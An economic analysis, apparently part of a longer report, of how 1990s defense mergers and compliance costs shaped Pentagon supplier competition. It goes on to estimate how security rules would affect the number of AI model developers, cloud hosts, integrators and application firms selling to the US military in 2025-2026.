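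The size of the merging firms also counts against the regulatory explanation. Of the nine companies in the four big mergers, eight were among the Pentagon's 16 largest contractors in 1990. These firms could spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in sales. If that cost had been the main pressure, the smallest contractors should have been the first to sell or leave the industry, and the top 100 should have gained share from everyone else.

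At the time, industry spokesmen attributed the mergers to a merger wave across American industry and to a fall in defense spending so steep that only consolidation could remove the excess capacity, according to Brookings' *Merger Mania*. They did not blame regulation, though they had no obvious reason to leave it out if it had mattered. The Pentagon's 2022 list of causes (budget cuts, low interest rates and the scarcity of new programs) also omits regulation, but this is weaker evidence because the Pentagon writes many of the rules.

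The government policy that most directly favored mergers was a subsidy, the offer to reimburse restructuring costs. Compliance costs were at most a minor cause of the mergers.

### Why didn't new firms replace the old ones?

None of the ten weapon categories in the Pentagon's count had more suppliers in 2020 than in 1998, and four had fewer, even though defense spending rose moderately at the end of the 1990s and rapidly after 2001. That growth should have made room for new suppliers. Heavy rules might have kept them out, but so might the cost of designing a warship, the long wait between programs, and contracts that leave the original supplier in control of the technical data a competitor would need.

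Perry ordered the best-known attempt to measure the burden of the rules. For *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994), the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand studied ten contractor sites and asked managers to estimate how much they would save on each activity if they could replace Pentagon rules and oversight with the best commercial practice. The firm identified more than 120 requirements that together added 18% to the price the Pentagon paid. The ten costliest accounted for nearly half of that.

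The consultants did not try to measure the benefits of the rules, and they warned against applying the figure to the whole industry. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) compared it with the results of a Pentagon project in which ten contractors looked for oversight they could eliminate. On work worth about $9.6 billion, they identified savings of only $119 million, or about 1%. Some of the rules made good business sense, and the firms would have imposed similar ones on themselves. The Pentagon replied that the project was unfinished and that drawing conclusions from it was "pure speculation". One participant had put its cost premium at 9% and was aiming to save 5%. But four of the ten contractors were no longer actively looking for much larger savings.

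GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994) had earlier reported a figure close to the consultants' 18%. Officials at 12 companies told the auditors that federal rules and contract specifications raised their costs by 19% on average, but the auditors found no documents to support this. The similarity of the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest on what contractors believed about their own costs.

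These studies show that compliance added costs, probably well under 18% if the useful rules are excluded, but they can't show that it reduced the number of firms. Both covered companies that already sold to the government, so they left out any that had quit or never tried. Neither separately measured the costs a newcomer must pay before its first sale, which are the biggest barrier to entry. The closest measure is negotiation time. Seven of the 12 companies estimated that a federal contract took an extra six months to negotiate, a delay that a small firm with no other defense income would find hard to finance.

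GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) reports that many companies outside the traditional defense industry find working with the Pentagon expensive, slow and cumbersome. This later evidence is a better guide to entry, because these firms might have competed with the five giants. But they were explaining their own choices, and a company with a booming commercial business may have little reason to put up with any inconvenience. Private spending on research had also grown far faster than the Pentagon's, so defense work would have become less attractive by comparison even if the rules had stayed the same.

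General Motors, Ford and Goodyear all sold their defense subsidiaries to the defense giants, as The National Interest's *If You Want to Fix Defense Contracting, Mergers Aren't the Problem* noted. These sales fit the regulatory explanation better than the big mergers do, because a carmaker with a small defense division has to keep government-approved accounts that are no use to the rest of its business. But it might equally have sold because budgets were falling and a defense company was offering a good price. Nobody seems to have established which reason mattered more.

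The loss of small suppliers continued long after the 1990s. The number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, although the money going to small businesses rose, according to GAO's *Small Business Contracting* (2021). Rising fixed costs would produce this pattern, but larger companies showed it too, which suggests the cause was not specific to small firms. The cybersecurity rules that worry small contractors today can't have started the decline, because the deadline for meeting the NIST standard was the end of 2017.

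Some of the loss came from how the Pentagon and its prime contractors buy. As the Pentagon made contracts broader and more complex, large companies bid for them together and promised one another much of the subcontracting. Some of these companies cut their number of subcontractors by as much as half to get better prices, according to Government Executive's *Defense encounters obstacles to small business contracting* (2004), which reported on a GAO review. A small machine shop could therefore have lost its place even if it had met every rule.

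Officials seem unsure why firms leave. A paper in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* charts a fall in the number of prime contractors from fiscal year 2015 to 2022 and quotes a senior Pentagon figure asking in 2023, "Why are people not staying, and how do we draw people in?" The Heritage Foundation's *The State of Competition in the Defense Industry* (2022) argued that better buying practices would bring more firms in, and warned the Pentagon against overregulating. This is a reasonable interpretation of the complaints, but it has little other evidence behind it.

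A proper test would compare how many firms entered defense work before and after a particular rule changed, as Ryan did for cement plants. No such study of the 1990s reforms seems to exist. The rules very likely made entry slower and more expensive for commercial and small firms, and so helped the five giants keep the position they had gained by merging. The effect was probably modest in fighters, warships and missiles, where there were so few programs that even a lightly regulated market would have supported only a few suppliers. It may have been larger in parts and software, where design costs much less and compliance is a bigger share of a newcomer's costs.

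## What did that consolidation do to competition, prices and innovation?

In the most careful test of how the 1990s mergers affected competition and prices, Carril and Duggan found that the mergers reduced competition for Pentagon contracts. They did not find the higher prices that would be expected with fewer contractors.

### Isolating the effect of the mergers

A simple comparison of concentrated and competitive markets would be weak evidence of what concentration causes. A firm that invents a better radar may take over its market and also win contracts without a competition, because officials can see that no rival's radar is as good. Concentration and uncompetitive buying would then rise together without one causing the other.

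Carril and Duggan got around this by using the four big mergers. They took the Pentagon's records of unclassified contracts worth $25,000 or more from fiscal years 1985 to 2001. The records contain 4.3 million entries and cover more than $3.5 trillion, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). They sorted the spending into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, ships and medical services. Each merger affected some of these markets heavily and others very little, depending on what the two firms had been selling.

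If two firms hold s₁ and s₂ percent of a market, their merger raises the HHI by

(s₁ + s₂)² − s₁² − s₂² = 2s₁s₂

A merger of two firms with 10% market share each adds 200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, while a very large firm's purchase of a tiny rival adds almost nothing. The 1995 merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta had both kinds of effect, in different markets.

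| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | HHI rise expected from the merger | Actual rise in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 1 | about 60 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 189 | about 300 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 210 | about 400 |

The expected rise depends only on market shares before the merger, so later inventions or sudden changes in buying habits can't affect it. Carril and Duggan used it to predict concentration in each market, then checked whether buying changed more in markets with higher predicted concentration. They also allowed for lasting differences between products and for changes that affected the whole Pentagon in a given year.

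An increase of 200 points raised the share of money spent without competition, or on a single bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42%. It also moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee and so bears the risk of an overrun. Cost-plus contracts made up about 15% of spending in the average market, so this was an increase of a third. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of roughly 2 to 12 percentage points for competition and 1 to 10 for cost-plus.

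The blocked merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman served as a placebo test. If contractors had simply been merging in markets where competition was already declining, it should also have declined in the markets these two shared, but it did not. Carril and Duggan also simulated mergers between randomly chosen large contractors. About 4% of these produced a competition result as statistically strong as the real one, and about 8% produced a cost-plus contract result as strong as the real one, so the evidence for the competition finding is stronger.

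Competition declined in the markets most affected by the mergers relative to other markets, but these results do not show a decline across the Pentagon. The share of all contract actions open to competition rose from 70.5% in fiscal year 1990 to 77.4% in 2000, and among the top five contractors it rose from 36.4% to 51.4%.

### Why didn't costs rise?

The contract records contain no unit prices, so Carril and Duggan looked for indirect signs of higher costs. Total spending fell by about 9% for each 200-point rise in the HHI, but the Pentagon may have bought less rather than paid lower prices. Contract changes after signing, which often add to the cost, became less common, and cancellations may have too.

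They also compared 118 major weapons programs run by the merging contractors with 76 run by other firms. A merger raised a program's estimated total cost by 1% to 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error runs from about 9% lower to 13% higher, so they could have missed a billion-dollar increase on a $10 billion program. Many of the programs studied also began before the mergers, when the Pentagon had more firms to choose from.

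Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is buyer power. Lockheed Martin earned about 70% of its revenue from the US government, so if it overcharged on one aircraft it risked losing the next. They acknowledged that the mergers might instead have made the firms more efficient, and left it to later research to distinguish the two explanations. Such research could compare missiles, which have almost no buyer besides the US government, with fuel or medical services, which have many. If buyer power held prices down, mergers should have raised prices more in the second group.

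The shift to cost-plus contracts is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Carril and Duggan suggested that the mergers may have given contractors the bargaining power to move the risk of overruns onto the government, but a buyer strong enough to hold down prices should have been able to refuse such terms. The rules that make contractors justify their prices with cost data could resolve the conflict, since they may have limited prices even after competition weakened. If so, some of the paperwork that discourages new suppliers also protects the Pentagon from being overcharged by existing ones.

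The restraint on prices may not have lasted. The data end in 2001, less than four years after the last of the mergers, and cover a period when budgets were mostly falling and contractors badly needed work. The threat to give the next contract to another firm also works only if another firm is competing for it. In 2019 Boeing withdrew from the competition to build a new intercontinental missile, complaining that the terms were unfair, and Northrop Grumman received the contract without a rival. The top five's share of contract dollars fell to 23.8% by 2010 but was back up to 30.2% in 2016.

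A contractor can also exploit weaker competition without raising its price. Carril and Duggan gave the example of one that cuts back on field testing, which would make the weapon worse. They had no direct measure of quality, and they could not tell whether a few large firms had gained more influence over the officials who buy from them.

### Few sources and thin capacity

When the Department of Defense reviewed competition in 2022, it noted that earlier studies had found no strong link between consolidation and the price of weapons programs. It was more worried about supply. The number of prime contractors for missiles and munitions had fallen from 30 to seven in three decades, and three sources supplied 90% of missiles. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, had one prime contractor, and larger firms were positioning themselves to buy the small specialists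 that might have become that contractor's rivals.

With so few sources, a fire or a strike at one plant can hold up deliveries, and officials have nowhere else to place an urgent order. Consolidation only partly explains the limited capacity. When money is tight, the military services tend to postpone munitions purchases, and suppliers leave the market as a result. A new supplier needs explosion-proof equipment and a large site, because regulations require distance between explosives and other buildings. Few firms would pay for that to serve a buyer that keeps postponing its orders.

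Defense and space production has grown only modestly since 1991, while total US industrial production has grown by 60%, according to the White House's *Strengthening the United States Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The White House partly attributed the slow growth to lower federal spending on weapons and military research.

Competition for Pentagon contracts has not collapsed overall. The Pentagon competed an average of 54% of its contract dollars between 2012 and 2021, the same share Carril and Duggan recorded for 1985 to 2001, although the two measures may not match exactly. For major weapons and equipment, the competed share ranged from only 15% to 40%. Concentration isn't the only cause of uncompetitive buying. In fiscal year 2025, 7,294 companies that received at least 90% of their money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competition took in $97 billion, up 57% in a year, according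 to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026). Bloomberg Government attributed the increase to the Pentagon's push to buy faster.

### Did the big contractors stop innovating?

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, identified the largest defense contractors of the past two decades and every defense contractor those firms had bought since 1976. Mergers had turned 225 companies into six, while the group's share of contract dollars stayed at around 35%. The fall from 225 to six is partly built into the method, which counts only firms that one of the largest contractors eventually bought. The number of other Pentagon contractors barely changed, from 25,339 in 1976 to 24,656 in 2018.

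The evidence on the group's patents is more worrying. Later inventors cite a patent when they build on it, so citations give a rough measure of its influence. In 1976 the group's patents drew about 15% more citations than comparable ones. By 2019 they drew 15% fewer, or 40% fewer excluding the big contractors' citations of one another, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers. Their 2024 draft gave 60% instead of 40%. In 2019 the surviving big contractors earned $8 of profit for every dollar they spent on research, compared with $5.50 at similar firms.

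The group's patent numbers kept pace with those of other US firms until the early 1990s and then fell behind. The mergers could explain this, but so could the budget cuts of the same years, and there is no comparison between markets like the one that made Carril and Duggan's study convincing. Patents also miss secret work. Citations had been declining since the 1970s, and *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) traces part of the problem to that decade, when the military cut its funding of university research. Fewer people with doctorates then went into the defense industry, and science-based defense patents eventually declined in the technologies most exposed to the funding cuts. Consolidation came too late to have started the decline, though it may have made it worse.

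The evidence is stronger on how the Pentagon asks for new technology. The Air Force gives small firms research awards through competitions. Its conventional competitions specify the product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm may propose anything it thinks the Air Force could use. Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that had never won such an award before. They compared applicants that scored just high enough to win with those that just missed, since firms so close to the cutoff should otherwise be similar.

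| Outcome after winning | Average among all applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the program | 16.6% | +11.4 points | no clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 points | no clear effect |
| New patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | possibly negative |
| At least two more awards from the same kind of program | 3.1% | no clear effect | +9.3 points |

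A conventional award from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program mostly helped a firm win more awards. Policymakers call firms that depend on these awards "SBIR mills". By 2019 only about a quarter of the Pentagon's SBIR money went to firms that had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy. All the firms are small, so the same suppliers can keep winning even in a market with many competitors.

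The estimates are imprecise. Open competitions also attracted younger firms and more from places like Silicon Valley, but the open awards worked for 507 firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions too, so the new applicants don't explain the whole difference. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) also reported success in some areas. Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, won its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019. Five years later the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two firms to build a new type of drone aircraft.

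### When the Pentagon is a minor customer

The effect on competition should carry over to AI, because it follows from having fewer eligible bidders. In the earlier example, compliance costs reduced a market from ten equal firms to seven and raised the HHI by about 430 points. By Carril and Duggan's estimate, that would raise the share of spending on contracts with no competition or a single bid by about 15 percentage points. This figure is rough, because they studied mergers between large firms, and the loss of several small suppliers would barely change the HHI.

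Their explanation for the stable prices doesn't apply as easily to AI. Lockheed Martin depends on the government, while the big model developers and cloud companies earn most of their revenue from other customers. A developer with small Pentagon sales has little to lose by overcharging, but also little to gain, so the share of revenue matters less than what each firm can do if the Pentagon takes its business away. A missile line without orders stands idle, whereas an AI developer can move its engineers and computing power to work for a bank or a hospital. The Pentagon's threat to buy elsewhere is therefore weaker against an AI developer, even if another supplier exists.

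The Pentagon benefits when its suppliers also compete for commercial customers. Howell and colleagues argued that selling a technology commercially as well as to the military restrains its cost and improves its quality. If businesses can buy the same AI model, officials can see what they pay for it. This protection weakens as the product becomes more specialized for military use. A version adapted to run on a Secret network has only government buyers, so there may be no commercial price to compare it with.

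Unlike the big developers, Larkfield and other firms that build tools for military jobs may sell to almost no one but the military, as may some integrators. The record of the weapons makers is a better guide to this part of the market, including the risk that suppliers disappear when the budget shrinks. In a 2025 symposium paper, Driessnack warned against comparing the defense market with commercial ones because the Pentagon acts as its single buyer. That objection is fair for targeting software but much weaker for a general model that companies use worldwide.

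Innovation is less of a worry for general models, because a developer with only two rivals for Pentagon contracts may have many more for business customers, whom it would lose if it neglected research. The Pentagon is more likely to have trouble getting the developer to work on features that only soldiers need, such as the ability to work without an internet connection. Open competitions may help, since Howell and colleagues found that they worked better for firms outside the traditional defense sectors.

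Commercial sales pay for most of the cost of building a model, so a cut in the defense budget would not close a general developer as it might close a missile plant. But that independence also means the developer can afford to stop supplying the military over price, paperwork or how the military wants its model to behave, whereas Lockheed Martin would lose most of its business if it did the same.

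## Who supplies AI to the US military now?

As of December 2026, four companies host most of the Pentagon's commercial cloud work, and three developers supply the general AI models open to all its staff. Palantir, a data software company, is the leading integrator. Hundreds of newer firms sell drones and specialized software but receive a very small share of the Pentagon's contract money.

### Cloud hosts

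The four cloud companies are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave each of them a place on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion that covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. They compete for individual orders, so a place on the contract guarantees almost no revenue.

Scale is the main reason so few companies provide Secret clouds. A provider has to build data centers with no connection to the public internet, staff them with cleared employees and rent them to a handful of agencies. A company that already runs a huge commercial cloud can reuse its designs and software. An early start also helped Amazon, which began building a cloud for the CIA under a 2013 contract worth about $600 million, years before most of its rivals had anything similar. Security rules add to the cost, but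 a firm without a large commercial cloud would struggle to compete even under light rules.

### Model developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). A year later, The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. They showed that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks.

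Vincent (2026), a reporter for DefenseScoop, writes that Anthropic worked with Palantir and AWS to make Claude the first frontier model on classified networks. For a time, Claude had no rival there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". A market with one seller has an HHI of 10,000, the highest possible.

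The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over use restrictions, and reached agreements with xAI and OpenAI the same month. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at impact levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for Secret data, and level 7 is a label commonly used for Top Secret and other highly sensitive networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the eight, which include SpaceX, now the owner of xAI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle later that day.

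| Company | Main business | Prototype award, July 2025 | Classified agreement, May 2026 | Model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Models and cloud | Yes | Yes | Since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Models | Yes | Yes | Since August 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Rockets, satellites and models | Yes, as xAI | Yes | Since August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Models | Yes | No | Planned, then dropped |
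| Reflection | Models | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Cloud and software | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Chips | No | Yes | No |

The Pentagon called all eight "frontier" AI companies, which overstates how many models it has to choose from. It did not specify what each would supply. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia make their own models but are mainly useful to the military for computing. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about the agreements in July. Google, OpenAI and xAI are the established frontier developers on the list.

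In the agreements, the companies promised resources to deploy their products, but each product still has to go through the approval process for an authorization to operate. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), by September the military was using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, its main AI system for targeting. So at least two of the three developers had passed the approval process, and this part of the market had become less concentrated within a year while the security rules for classified networks stayed much the same.

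Compliance costs can't explain why there are so few frontier developers. The ceiling on each July 2025 award was more than 300 times the SBA's highest estimate for CMMC Level 2, and training a frontier model can cost more than the award. The cost of chips, electricity and researchers had limited the number of developers before the Pentagon began buying.

The Pentagon itself then chose which of these firms could sell to it, and its choices are hard to assess from outside. Warren (2026) asked how officials had picked Reflection, and whether anyone had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., a partner at one of Reflection's investors. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an answer.

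### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved for CUI at impact level 5. More than a million people had used it within two months and 1.3 million by May.

Officials had said from the start that models from other developers would follow. In February 2026 the War Department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. But ChatGPT Mil, the version for military staff, went live only on 31 August, alongside Grok. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of security testing. OpenAI could afford almost any compliance bill, so its wait of more than six months suggests that the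 approval process slows even the richest firms. Engineering and contract talks may account for part of the delay.

Google's model was the only one on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. Google was the only one of the three developers with its own large cloud business, which may have helped it launch first. If the three models were now used equally, the HHI for GenAI.mil would be about 3,330. The true figure is probably higher because of Google's head start, but the Pentagon does not publish use by model.

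GenAI.mil seems to be of little use to application firms so far. In September an official told Vincent that it had no API access, so other software could not send requests to its models. If that is still true, Larkfield can't build its maintenance tool on GenAI.mil and has to get a model through an approved cloud or an integrator.

### Integrators

Palantir's software combines data from many military sources and presents it to commanders and analysts. The company took over Google's work on Project Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, following protests by thousands of Google employees. Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, an image-recognition firm, also worked on the project, according to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), but Palantir owns the resulting platform. Maven is now a permanent program with long-term funding.

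In the summer of 2025 the Army combined many of its Palantir contracts into one ten-year agreement worth up to $10 billion. A year later Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, committed the department to spending up to $243.9 million on Palantir software through March 2027. In his memo he gave none of the usual legal reasons for buying without competition, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024, roughly half of it without competition.

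Palantir has even done well from commercial solutions openings, a simplified buying procedure that the Pentagon uses partly to attract new suppliers. It won $27 million through them in fiscal year 2025, 40% of the unclassified total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). The sums are small, so a single $19.6 million award from the Chief Digital and AI Office accounts for most of Palantir's lead.

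Palantir's main rivals are older government contractors. Dawson, Denford and Desouza found in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate federal AI contracts by total value. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and the other three supply it with technology and staff. They already have cleared employees, secure buildings and long experience of military networks, which a newcomer would need years to acquire. Security rules therefore probably influence this layer more than they influence the choice of model developers. The Pentagon has also strengthened Palantir's position by combining contracts and buying from it without competition.

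### Application and drone firms

New firms have entered most easily at the top of the market. Every year, the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, ranks the 100 leading national security companies with private investors. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) reports that the number of companies eligible for the list rose from about 300 to 1,200 in four years, and that more than a third of the 2026 list was new. The ranking covers much more than AI, including nuclear batteries and lunar rovers.

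Anduril, the drone maker, is the most successful of these firms. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anduril has a ten-year military contract for over $20 billion in products and services. On paper, that is twice the size of Palantir's agreement with the Army. Investors value Anduril at $61 billion, Shield AI, which writes software to fly aircraft without pilots, at $12.5 billion, and Saronic, which builds autonomous boats, at $9.25 billion. Mach Industries raised $300 million in 2026 and won a contract for a large drone that the Navy could launch from aircraft carriers.

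Private money explains much of this growth. Venture capital firms put $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*. A start-up with hundreds of millions of dollars can hire a security team and wait two years for its first large contract. Its success is therefore poor evidence that a firm like Larkfield could do the same, since Larkfield would have to pay for the same certificate out of its sales.

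### Entering through another firm's platform

The newcomers that reached sensitive networks fastest had help from companies already operating there. AWS provided an approved cloud, so Anthropic did not have to build a Secret data center, and Palantir provided software that military analysts already used. OpenAI's models had a similar route through Microsoft, which offers them in its classified government cloud.

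Palantir now sells this kind of access as a service. Its FedStart program lets other vendors run their software in an environment Palantir has already secured. Palantir deals with the officials who grant an authorization to operate, prepares the compliance documents and monitors the system afterwards. Vendors pay based on usage, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. Anthropic joined FedStart in 2025.

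FedStart turns a fixed cost into one that grows with sales, which helps a small firm a lot. Lower fixed costs also let the market support more suppliers. But Larkfield would still have some fixed costs, because it would have to protect any CUI on its own computers and get a facility clearance for classified work. It would also depend on Palantir, which sells its own software and could become a competitor.

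xAI took a different path by becoming part of a company with a long record of defense work. It was founded only in 2023 and won its prototype award two years later. SpaceX, its new owner, has launched military satellites for years, and Grok appears on GenAI.mil under the name Starshield AI, after SpaceX's government business. xAI had won the prototype award on its own, so the merger can't explain how it entered the market. It may have made the later security approvals easier, since SpaceX already had cleared staff and facilities.

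### How concentrated is the spending?

The best public count of AI contracts is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which covers the 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The Pentagon had 1,319 of them, with a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the federal total. Agencies across the whole government had committed only $7.2 billion, so most of the potential value is money they may spend later or never.

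Large vendors dominate these contracts by value, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two. In the same researchers' 2022 count, small firms dominated, many of them near military bases. The researchers see the many small vendors as a sign of a healthy market, but the number of small vendors is weak evidence of competition if most of the money goes to large ones.

They did not publish an HHI, but Palantir's contribution to one can be roughly estimated. If the $7.2 billion total included all of Palantir's $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, its share would be 44%. If the total included none of them, adding them would make its share 31%. Palantir alone would then contribute between about 950 and 2,000 points to the HHI. This estimate treats everything Palantir sells as AI, and the two figures don't cover exactly the same period, so the true share could well be lower.

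Newer firms look much smaller next to all Pentagon buying. The Pentagon committed $521 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) examined nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Chief Digital and AI Office or large stakes in firms with such awards. Together they had more than $5.8 billion set aside for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

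| Group | Approximate share of Pentagon contract dollars |
|---|---|
| Five largest prime contractors | One third |
| Nine AI companies, all Pentagon work | 1.1% |
| 100 leading defense technology firms with private investors | 0.5% |
| All "nontraditional" contractors | 25% |

A nontraditional contractor, the category in the last row, is any firm that has not worked under the government's full cost accounting rules in the past year. The definition covers more than 90% of contractors, including many ordinary commercial companies, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*, so the 25% does not measure how well start-ups are doing.

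The 0.5% figure is also uncertain. It implies about $2.6 billion, but Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026) puts federal obligations to such firms at $4.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, up 22% in a year. Work for civilian agencies could explain the gap, since the list includes Blue Origin, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Even if all $4.3 billion had come from the Pentagon, the share would be only 0.8%.

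These data have large gaps. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions misses a drone contract that never uses the term and picks up some projects where AI plays only a minor part. Public totals also leave out classified contracts, and the Pentagon gave no values for the May 2026 agreements.

Other transaction agreements are also hard to track. These flexible deals are exempt from most purchasing rules, and the Pentagon now prefers them for buying software. It signed 7,400 in 2024, worth $18 billion, up from about 1,700 in 2019. OpenAI's $200 million prototype award was also an other transaction agreement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the main public database of federal spending does not cover these agreements. It also reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had or what they were worth.

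Contract records also credit the whole payment to the prime contractor, even if some of the money goes to another company for a model or a server. When the Army pays Palantir, for example, the records show all of it as Palantir's revenue. Washington Technology ranks government contractors by prime contracts alone, and AWS entered its top 100 for the first time in 2026, at number 82. AWS's servers carry a lot of government work, but it ranks low because other firms often buy its cloud services and resell them. The figures therefore overstate the integrators' share and understate that of the cloud hosts and model developers.

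## Would heavy security rules leave only a few suppliers?

Heavy security rules would probably leave the Pentagon with about as many frontier model developers as it has now, because the cost of training has already limited them to a handful. The rules would do more harm among application firms. Some small niches could drop to a single direct seller, and many firms would sell to the military only through an integrator, which would concentrate that layer further.

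Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many suppliers would remain in each layer. The ranges here are original estimates based on the official CMMC cost figures, the free-entry formula n = √(S/F) and a few assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

### Training costs limit the number of model developers

The research group Epoch AI identifies OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI as the frontier developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. Three of the five now supply general models to the Pentagon.

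Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, more than twice its revenue, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. About $2.7 billion of that paid for running models for customers, a cost that grows with sales. The other $7 billion went to research computing and staff, and most of that cost is fixed.

Suppose a typical developer has fixed costs of $5 billion a year, and a new rule makes it spend another $200 million a year on security. The $200 million is an assumption, because developers don't usually publish their security budgets. It would pay for 400 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $80 million for buildings and equipment. The size of the market cancels out of the formula, so the number of firms changes by a factor of

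√(5.0 / 5.2) ≈ 0.98

The market then supports about 2% fewer developers. Five become 4.9, so in practice nobody leaves. To push out one developer in five, the rules would have to raise fixed costs by 56%, or $2.8 billion a year. Security costs also become relatively smaller as training gets more expensive. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

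The formula leaves out a developer's option to stay in the AI business but stop selling to the military. A developer considering this would compare the $200 million with its profit from defense work. At a 25% margin, it would need $800 million a year in military sales to break even, and each of the Pentagon's July 2025 prototype awards was worth at most $200 million in total. On these numbers, every developer should stop selling to the military.

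Heavy security rules probably wouldn't leave only a few model developers, because developers have their own reasons to protect their models. Weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop attract thieves whoever the customer is, and some developers have already promised to secure theirs against criminal groups and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a developer would have spent three-quarters of the $200 million anyway, the military rule adds only $50 million, which $200 million a year in defense sales would cover. Crowell & Moring also suggested that the Pentagon's AI rules could become a de facto standard for the wider market, and commercial customers would then share the cost. The forecast for this layer therefore depends heavily on how much of the required security developers would buy without the rule.

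### Where security would bind

The same $200 million would be a serious problem for a smaller lab. Labs of this size rarely disclose their finances, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Neither could sell to the Pentagon, but an American lab with a similar budget would face the same problem. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, converted to a full year, and leaves out the cost of running models for customers.

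| Developer | Approximate fixed costs per year | Rise from a $200 million security bill | Fall in the number of firms of this type that a market supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7 billion | 3% | 1% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | $610 million | 33% | 13% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $370 million | 54% | 20% |

The last column understates the problem because it assumes that every firm in the market is the same size. MiniMax earned $53 million in nine months, so a $200 million bill would be almost three times its yearly revenue. If it had to compete against Anthropic for the same contract, it would probably give up.

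Some American newcomers have far more money. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that had raised $3 billion by April 2025, could pay $200 million a year, although that would use up 7% of the money annually. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects another newcomer, Thinking Machines Lab, to have about 0.7 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028. It lowered the top of its range because sites of that size need so much capital. A lab that can raise this much can also afford a security team. The rules would mostly block firms with a good model but a modest budget, such as a university spin-off that trains a small model to read radar signals.

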